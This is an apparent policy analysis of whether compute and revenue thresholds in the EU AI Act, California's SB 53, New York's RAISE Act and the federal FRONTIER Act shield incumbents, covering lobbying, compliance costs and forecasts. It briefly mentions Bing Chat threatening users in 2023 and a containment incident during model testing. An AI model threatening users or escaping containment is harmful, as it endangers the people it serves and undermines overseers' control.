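Anthropic would have had trouble supporting the bill under its own conditions for preemption. The bill's compute threshold is ten times the one Anthropic proposed, and it has no whistleblower protections, which Anthropic wanted under any enforcement system. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, calls the whistleblower section the best-designed part of the June draft and criticises the sponsors for leaving it out of the bill. By September, according to Axios, Anthropic had split from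 OpenAI and Google on AI safety legislation. It had also left ITI, a trade group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, after the group opposed several bills on chip exports and security that Anthropic did not want blocked.

There is less evidence about Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but trade groups that represent large technology companies reacted quickly to the June draft. NetChoice called it "commendable", especially because it would create a federal standard. TechNet welcomed a debate about national rules that would avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation".

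NetChoice's reaction differed from its position in 2024, when it attacked SB 1047's definition of a covered model and the agency's power to change it. The June draft used the same 10^26 FLOP threshold and required audits twice a year, but it also included preemption of state law. NetChoice therefore seems to have cared less about the compute number than about who was making the rules. That fits a wish for one national law, or for relief from state laws, better than it fits either claim about thresholds.

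### The bill's progress

The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. According to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026), in August co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September and new language on keeping models contained during testing, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) followed on 16 September. A day later, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

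In early December, New York and Illinois were still preparing for their own laws to take effect on 1 January 2027. The current Congress ends two days later, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. The sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and companies could argue again about every number in it.

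## Do these thresholds burden new entrants, and what do entrants ask for?

Thresholds can act as a moat only if they cover the companies an incumbent would want to hold back. By mid-2025, the EU's 10^25 threshold covered a few of them. The research group Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of the models, and six came from the much smaller companies Mistral, Inflection and China's Zhipu. Only two models, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above the American threshold of 10^26, and neither xAI nor Anthropic was a small company by then.

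The list is approximate. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI inferred some of the figures from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Some of the smaller companies' models were also very close to the EU's threshold. Epoch AI put Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 and Inflection-2 at 1.0 × 10^25, and it named 22 other models that might be above the threshold.

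Most AI start-ups are far below both thresholds because they don't train large models. Under New York's law, a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The question therefore concerns only the few entrants that train very large models of their own.

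### How many models the thresholds will cover

That group should grow quickly if the thresholds stay the same. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of models above each threshold up to 2028. The table gives the median forecast for the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
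| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Kumar and Manning assumed that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models for 2025 and 2026, and 30% for later years. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, assuming that the pattern from 2017 to 2023 would continue. In those years, developers together used roughly ten times as much compute on each size class as on the class a tenth as large, so each class held about the same number of models. They also let the largest model's share of each year's training compute vary from 5% to 50%, and the published intervals come from 1,000 runs with different values.

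The number of new models above a fixed threshold accelerates because, as the largest models grow, more size classes lie above it each year. Kumar and Manning expect a threshold set at one-tenth the size of the largest model to capture only 14 to 16 new models a year, with no clear upward trend.

The intervals contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but Kumar and Manning had built the model with data from those years, so this is a fairly weak test. Their data also come from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which misses many obscure ones, so the medians are probably too low as a count of all models. They could be too high as a count of models with legal duties, because they include Chinese models that nobody offers in Europe or the United States. Epoch AI's own projection, which Maldonado cites, is even less certain. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025)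 gives a central figure of 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with plausible extremes of 10 and 80.

Both forecasts count models rather than companies. If the ratio of developers to models stayed the same as on the mid-2025 list, 165 models by the end of 2028 would mean about 60 developers above 10^25. The number will probably be lower, because the same companies keep releasing new models. Even so, a threshold that covered three or four small developers in 2025 could cover several times as many within a few years.

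### What compliance costs

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs in the EU predates the AI Act. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (December 2023) estimated the cost of complying with the duties in the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version then under negotiation.

| Training compute | Internal evaluations | External evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
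|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Only the €360,000 for documentation and quality management does not change with compute. It makes up 37% of the total at 10^25 FLOP and about a quarter at 10^26. The other costs grow much more slowly than compute, and a hundredfold increase in compute raises the total by about 70%. None of the cost depends on how many customers the model has, so it is the kind of fixed cost that the moat claim is based on.

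The percentages in the last column are small partly because The Future Society compared the cost of the duties with the full price of the chips, staff and energy, which was almost €2 billion for a 10^26 FLOP model. The computing for a training run of that size cost about $100 million at the time, and the duties come to about 1.5% of that. The Future Society also wanted stricter rules for models above 10^24 FLOP, so a low estimate supported its argument, although using San Francisco salaries and allowing for a failed first evaluation raised its estimate.

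The estimate assumes that every company already has a team testing its models for dangerous behaviour, so it covers only the extra staff. This is its most important assumption for entrants, because a start-up without such a team would have to hire one. The start-up would also have to pay for protecting the model from theft, which the final Act requires and the estimate leaves out.

Much higher estimates exist, but they measure the cost of compliance for AI systems, not the cost of crossing a compute threshold. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that compliance costs up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, and up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17% figure dates from 2021, two years before negotiators put a compute threshold in the Act. Germany's statistical office expected compliance for a high-risk system to cost roughly $600,000 at first and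 $100,000 a year afterwards, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The EU's Code of Practice contains no cost estimate for systemic-risk models.

The closest estimate for the American state laws covers an early version of New York's RAISE Act that still required audits. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several chatbots to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000. Rinehart was arguing against the bill and works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

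The US Commerce Department estimated that all covered companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reporting rule it proposed in 2024. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) calculates that this is 333 hours per company if the rule covered 15 companies, the most the department expected. The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA all told the department that its estimate was much too low.

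All of these are guesses made before the duties applied to anyone, and the ones that came from asking chatbots are especially unreliable. But none of the estimates for frontier developers comes near the $5 million a year in the earlier examples, so those examples probably exaggerate what a start-up would pay.

The EU's Code may still favour companies with several models. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a company that shows its most capable model is safe has much less to do for smaller versions with similar protections. An incumbent selling three sibling models can use one full assessment to support all three, while a start-up with a single model must do a full assessment for that model alone.

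Compliance costs may also fall. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI systems will soon do much of the work, such as running evaluations and drafting reports, and that this should reduce small firms' disadvantage. Automation would not help with duties that require human testers or a fixed waiting period.

### A start-up above both thresholds

A start-up with $50 million in yearly revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and sells it in both California and the EU would have very different duties in the two places.

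| | EU AI Act, at any revenue | SB 53, $50 million in revenue | SB 53, above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the authorities | Must notify the Commission | None | None |
| Testing | Evaluate the model, including adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks | None | Assess catastrophic risks as its own published framework describes |
| Documents | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Short transparency report | Longer transparency report and a safety framework |
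| Incidents | Report serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |
| Internal use of the model | Part of the risk assessment where relevant | None | Send the state a summary of risks, normally every three months |
| Fines | Yes, since August 2026 | None under SB 53 itself | Up to $1 million per violation |

In the EU, a start-up's compliance work can begin before its model exists. The start-up has to estimate its compute before a large training run and may have to notify the Commission before training ends, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*.

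*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires much less. The start-up's transparency report needs only seven items: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. One employee could probably write the report in a day. The start-up also must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or retaliate against certain employees who report them. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the Attorney General could not use them against a start-up that failed to report an incident.

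If the start-up's revenue passes $500 million during 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in January 2028, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. It must then publish a framework covering ten topics, review it every year, explain any material change within 30 days and give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. The same duties would apply at once if a large company bought the start-up and their combined revenue in the previous year was above $500 million. The start-up's duties in the EU would not depend on its revenue.

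The European duties are therefore more likely to shield incumbents from new entrants. The Future Society's figure of €1.4 million for a 10^26 model is about 3% of the start-up's revenue, but only 0.3% of the revenue of a company ten times its size. However, *SB 53 FAQs* puts the cost of a training run at 10^26 FLOP in the high tens of millions of dollars, so the start-up's run would cost well over $100 million. A company that can raise that much is unlikely to leave the market over €1.4 million, even if the true cost is several times higher.

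### What investors and smaller developers asked for

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes the fullest case for entrants, and would prefer no special rules for developing models. Its *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* argues that new laws should target harm to consumers instead. The firm also told the White House that some start-ups "have no lawyer on staff at all".

If lawmakers insist on a threshold, a16z wants it to depend on revenue. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) reject thresholds based on compute or training cost because small teams can now raise enough money to train very large models. They also think such thresholds are hard to apply when several companies contribute to one model. Their example is a small DeepSeek model built on Meta's Llama. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000,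 but all the research behind the model at both companies might have cost close to $1 billion.

This is a good objection to a threshold based on total cost. It is weaker against the laws now in force in California and the EU, whose thresholds depend mostly on the compute a company itself uses. A start-up that fine-tunes Llama on a modest budget is outside both laws' rules for model developers.

In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Appenzeller also calls any compute number "a time bomb" because chips keep getting faster. By a16z's figures, one leading chip performs about 4 × 10^15 operations per second, so it would take nearly 800 years to reach 10^26 operations. If chips became a thousand times faster over the next decade, as a16z says they did over the last, a single chip could reach that total in under ten months. The argument is sound over that period, but a revenue test would still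 exempt a hobbyist from the heavy duties.

Appenzeller and Perault criticise a $5 million revenue threshold proposed in Colorado as far too low. They are more favourable to a $100 billion threshold proposed in Texas, and to a $550 billion cut-off that members of Congress had used in a competition bill. The Texas figure is 200 times the $500 million that Anthropic later proposed to Congress. In 2025 it would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic as well as start-ups, leaving mostly the largest technology companies covered.

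Andreessen Horowitz's investments give it a reason to favor that result. The firm says in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) that its funds hold investments in "numerous AI development firms". These have included OpenAI, xAI and the smaller Mistral. A high revenue test would protect the start-ups in its portfolio, but in 2025 it would also have protected some of the companies those start-ups hoped to overtake.

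After California adopted its $500 million revenue threshold, a16z objected that a small company had reached $500 million in annual run rate after about 15 months and would fall into the same category as Google. This overstates the problem because run rate multiplies a recent month's sales by twelve, while California counts revenue from the previous calendar year. If the company's sales had grown steadily from zero, its revenue over the latest twelve months would have been about $300 million. To be covered, it would also need to have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. But the law might cover such a company a year later, when it could still have few employees and no compliance department.

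Developers of open models have gone further than asking for a size test. Mistral fought the EU's planned rules for foundation models in 2023, and Meta, which is not a new entrant, later asked for those rules to be removed. There is little evidence of which thresholds Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, or Cohere, a Canadian company that builds models for businesses, would have chosen. Cohere had no model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, so a higher EU threshold would probably have helped it only with future models.

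Entrants' backers agree with the moat claim on one point, that duties on model development would hurt entrants more than large companies. But the remedy they prefer for start-ups, a revenue test, is also in Anthropic's proposals. The disagreement is about companies with revenue between $500 million and $100 billion, and the most prominent of those are hardly new entrants.

### Companies below the threshold

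A threshold might also hold back companies it does not cover. A developer could train a smaller model than it wanted, or stay out of a market, to avoid the duties. New York Community Bancorp, which was just below the old $50 billion banking threshold, may have avoided deals to stay under it, but bank supervision was far more expensive than the AI duties.

AI developers seem to have little incentive to stay below the threshold unless their planned training run is only slightly above it. The European Commission said in 2024 that training a model at 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros, while The Future Society estimates that complying with the duties at that level costs about €1 million. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP might well trim it by 5%, but one planning 3 × 10^25 would have to give up two-thirds of its compute to save a few per cent of the training cost.

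Appenzeller says the start-ups he advises discuss whether to avoid regulated markets or slow their development. He is in a position to know, but he names no company that has done either, and his firm is campaigning against the rules. Kumar and Manning also thought regulation might lead companies to release fewer covered models, but did not estimate how many fewer.

The best-measured example of firms leaving a market comes from privacy law. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a working paper that found the EU's data protection regulation drove about a third of available apps from Google's app store. That regulation covered small app makers as well as large ones, so the finding is a reason to worry about rules without a size test, but much less so about a law whose heavy duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

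Customers and investors could extend the duties further than lawmakers intended. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, written for employers by the law firm Fisher Phillips, predicts that AI suppliers will copy SB 53's disclosures into their own documents and advises employers to ask suppliers whether they comply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that investors can also use safety frameworks to judge their exposure to AI risks. A start-up exempt from writing a framework might then need one to win a large contract or raise money.

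Customers and investors may come to expect a framework from start-ups. That could matter more to small developers than the law's light duties, and it would help incumbents even if the threshold stayed the same. So far, though, this is a law firm's prediction and a plausible use of published documents. Neither source measures how often a customer or investor has turned a start-up away for lacking a framework.

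## How well do public submissions show what firms want?

Companies know that customers, rivals and critics can read their public letters to lawmakers, so some requests are easier to make than others. Microsoft could tell a German ministry that the EU's threshold covered too many weak models, but no company could comfortably write that a threshold should cover more start-ups because they were taking its customers. Even if companies wanted both kinds of change equally, their letters would therefore contain more requests that fit the near-threshold claim than requests that fit the moat claim.

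How well a letter shows what a company wants also depends on when it was sent. Early on, a company may ask for more than it expects to get, so a request for 10^26 FLOP could come from a company that would accept 3 × 10^25. Later, it can earn goodwill without conceding much by endorsing a bill that will pass anyway, as OpenAI may have done when it praised Illinois's audit requirement in the month it became law.

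### What policy experts said about private lobbying

Private lobbying leaves few documents, so *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with people who had observed it. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, mostly with researchers and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups, along with one current and one former congressional staffer. Four interviews were with experts at European organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

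They showed each expert a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Persuading officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic influence | 10 | Funding university research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about a model or its training data |
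| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to well-known executives |
| Media influence | 7 | Sponsored articles and events |

Formal comments are only one part of companies' advocacy. If the experts were right about agenda-setting, companies exert much of their influence before anyone drafts a threshold for them to comment on.

Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. One mentioned efforts to raise compute thresholds in the EU AI Act so that it would cover fewer advanced models. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted the idea. One of those two said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". By contrast, a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them.

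Wei and colleagues also write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They cite press reports for this, including Perrigo's article on OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, so the claim is not additional evidence from their interviews.

The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed any law. The sample was small and not random, and the list of channels may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047, when few companies had a specific American threshold to lobby on. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

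### Who brings evidence to regulators

Companies can gain influence through formal comments by sending so much technical material that officials come to depend on it. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether it happens in federal AI policy.

The researchers gathered comments on 40 dockets, which are federal agencies' files on proposed rules or requests for information. They kept only dockets that had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. They also dropped attachments shorter than two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 of 13,698 comments. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared types of commenter while controlling for length.

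By their estimates, a business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Government bodies and civil society groups cited about as many as universities, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many as businesses. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. The gap between universities and businesses was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often.

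This is evidence against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with research. But a citation count is a rough measure of technical information. A developer can describe its own safety tests at length without citing anything, and a link to a technical report on a company's site may be counted as a website. The business category also covers every kind of company, so the averages are weak evidence about OpenAI or Google.

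Experts in nine of Wei and colleagues' interviews suggested that companies can also gain an advantage by keeping information to themselves. A comment with few sources fits that kind of influence quite well. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes.

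Casper and colleagues also describe a problem with sorting commenters by employer. A 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, and they found that five had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list. One of the five was a vice president at Meta. If academics with such ties comment under a university's name, a count like Tran and colleagues' will classify them as independent of industry.

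Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and government documents more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with the associations making the legal case. If so, someone who read only a company's own comment would miss part of its argument.

### Access to the drafting of the EU's Code

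*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that the European Commission approved nearly 400 organisations to take part in drafting the Code of Practice. But the Commission invited only the developers of general-purpose models, the companies that would have to follow the code, to separate workshops with the people leading the drafting.

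The other 350 or so organisations took part in larger online meetings, where they could not unmute themselves. They had to submit questions beforehand and vote on which ones officials should answer. According to the campaigners' sources, these organisations never received minutes of the developers' workshops. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

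The Commission rejected the criticism. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone "had the same opportunity to engage". That is hard to reconcile with workshops for one group only. Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. This was true in numbers, since developers made up less than a tenth of the organisations. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

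The workshops favoured companies that develop models, whatever their size, over everyone else. The invited companies included incumbents such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, but also the entrants Mistral and Silo AI, a Finnish developer.

The campaigners also saw confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. Both companies wanted the Code to treat "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as an optional risk for developers to consider, and used identical wording. The third draft included that change. Both companies also repeated Meta's public complaint that the Code went beyond the AI Act.

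These papers allow a rare comparison of private and public requests. Both are for lighter duties, although the private requests are more specific. The investigation describes no request for heavier duties on smaller developers, which is modest evidence that companies don't hide such requests in private papers. The evidence is only modest because a company must expect that a paper sent to several governments could leak.

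The two groups also objected to the consultants the Commission hired to help with the process. Wavestone, the lead firm, had a contract to help Microsoft bring its Copilot assistant to French companies, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) that the groups had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman. Wavestone would not say what work it did on the Code, and Intellera did not reply to the groups, but insiders told them that the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. Summarising comments could have affected which arguments the drafters noticed, but nobody has shown that it did.

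### Trade associations and political committees

A company can also let its trade association argue for an unpopular position. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Two of the European experts thought larger members may have more control over what an association says. If so, an association's letters are better evidence of what a large member such as Google wants than of what a small member wants.

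However, membership doesn't prove agreement. Anthropic belonged to ITI while the group was opposing bills that Anthropic did not want blocked, and Anthropic eventually left. The table below compares the positions of four companies with those of a group that each company belongs to, or that the company or its executives fund.

| Company | Its own position | Group | What the group did |
|---|---|---|---|
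| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53; wants binding federal duties | Public First, to which it gave $20 million | Supported the RAISE Act's sponsor for Congress |
| OpenAI | Wants Congress to build on the state laws | Leading the Future, which its president helps fund | Accepted the amended RAISE Act; campaigned against its sponsor |
| Google | Not on the legislature's list of supporters or opponents of SB 53 | CCIA | Opposed SB 53 unless amended |
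| Meta | Not on that list; asked the EU to drop its rules for general-purpose models | CCIA | Opposed SB 53 unless amended |

OpenAI's case is the most puzzling. Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. By mid-June, Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him. It is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, as Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026).

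An early advertisement argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Yet on 2 June, three weeks before the primary, OpenAI asked Congress to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The two positions may be compatible. Leading the Future says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. It opposed Bores's original bill, which differed from California's law, but not the version that New York later aligned with that law. A company that wants the same rules everywhere could take the same view. Brockman's donations are also his own, not OpenAI's. Leading the Future has other donors, such as Andreessen, whose firm would prefer no special rules for developing models, so the committee's advertisements may not match any one donor's opinion.

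Anthropic's spending is easier to reconcile with its letters. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, told Brown and colleagues that the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave it $20 million. Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of the campaign, groups favouring AI safety rules, including some backed by Anthropic, had spent $19 million supporting Bores, against Leading the Future's $8 million. A $20 million donation is better evidence that a company wants binding rules than a letter is. But it doesn't show why the company wants them, since it might fund the same candidate out of fear of dangerous AI or to burden its competitors.

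Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow assembly member who had supported the RAISE Act. Carson had said before the vote his side would "win either way", so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI thresholds.

Campaign filings identify only some donors. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First's super PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, so people at OpenAI funded both sides of the contest. The super PAC passed $3.3 million to an affiliate that backs Democrats, which also received nearly $10 million from a related nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit therefore supplied about three-quarters of the affiliate's money from these two sources, and nonprofits of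 this kind generally don't have to name their donors.

### When a rule matches a company's request

Even with every letter, donation and meeting note, researchers would still have to show that a company's lobbying caused a rule to change. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, argues that several generations of research on capture have mostly found that rules tend to match what an industry wants. That match could mean that officials were representing the people affected, had good reasons to give some companies' circumstances more weight, or had found that the public and the industry wanted the same thing.

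The EU's final rule on modified models met most of Microsoft's complaint, but the reason is unclear. The Commission may have given in to Microsoft, wanted to protect small companies, or decided that it could not supervise thousands of firms making minor changes. It is also unclear why discrimination was moved to the Code's optional risks. The AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and the drafters could have concluded for themselves that much weaker models can discriminate too.

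Carpenter and David Moss, who co-edited the book containing that chapter, define capture more narrowly than most critics of AI companies do. Their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires that regulation be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" through the industry's own "intent and action". One favourable change to a threshold would not meet it, even if a company had asked for the change.

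Because people disagree about the public interest, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers could compare an agency's decisions with the law it is carrying out. This comparison works for some disputes about thresholds. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the computation to be counted, so it would have been a warning sign if the Commission had excluded it at Microsoft's request. The comparison works less well for the 10^25 threshold itself, since the Act gives reasons for moving it in either direction. It doesn't work at all for the $500 million test in SB 53, because the legislature was still writing the law.

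An official document that mentions a company's comment doesn't necessarily show that the comment changed the rule. According to Tran and colleagues, Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups to reject their arguments, which Love thinks helps the agencies defend their rules in court.

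### Coding letters for direction

Researchers could still use submissions more systematically than critics of the companies usually do. They could split each letter into separate requests, one for each setting, and mark whether each request would widen the law's coverage, narrow it or leave it unchanged. They should compare each request with the text under discussion on the day of the letter, because a $500 million size test narrows a bill that has no size test but widens one that exempts every company below $1 billion. They should also record the company's revenue and largest model on that date, and whether the bill's passage was still in doubt.

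Four requests from earlier years show where this would be easy and where it would not.

| Request | Direction | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025: raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP | Narrower | Developers of models between 10^25 and 10^26, large and small |
| Anthropic, 2024: set SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Wider at first, narrower later | Companies that modify others' models |
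| Trade groups, 2025: base SB 53 on model risk instead of developer size | Unclear | Depends on which models count as risky |
| Anthropic, 2026: set a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a size test | Wider than state law for some, narrower for others | Adds large companies below 10^26; exempts small ones above it |

For the mixed cases, it would be better to apply each request to a fixed list of real developers and count who enters and who leaves than to use a label like "narrower". On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, Microsoft's request would have cut the number of models above the EU threshold from 33 to two, and the number of developers from 12 to two, xAI and Anthropic. It would have exempted OpenAI and Google for the time being, along with Mistral.

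At least two people should code each letter without seeing the company's name, because a coder who expects Anthropic to favour rules that keep out competitors may read that aim into its letter. Agreement could be hard to reach. In Tran and colleagues' study, four of the raters marked where citations appeared in six comments, and their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Deciding whether a request narrows a law takes much more judgement than finding citations.

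The public record has gaps that careful coding would not fix. Companies that are content with a bill often don't write, and others may stay silent because their trade association has written for them. Small developers with no policy staff are likely to send fewer and shorter comments, and a two-page minimum like Tran and colleagues' would exclude some of those comments. If a company persuades officials not to propose a rule, there may be no consultation and so no letter to code.

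Each government's disclosure rules also affect what the public can read. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* warns that EU institutions in Brussels, where the digital industry spends more than €150 million a year on lobbying, can now withhold whole classes of documents without explaining why for each one. Microsoft's request for a 10^26 threshold is public because the paper containing it is in Germany's lobby register. If Microsoft had made the request only in a Brussels meeting, a coder might have recorded no position on the threshold for the company.
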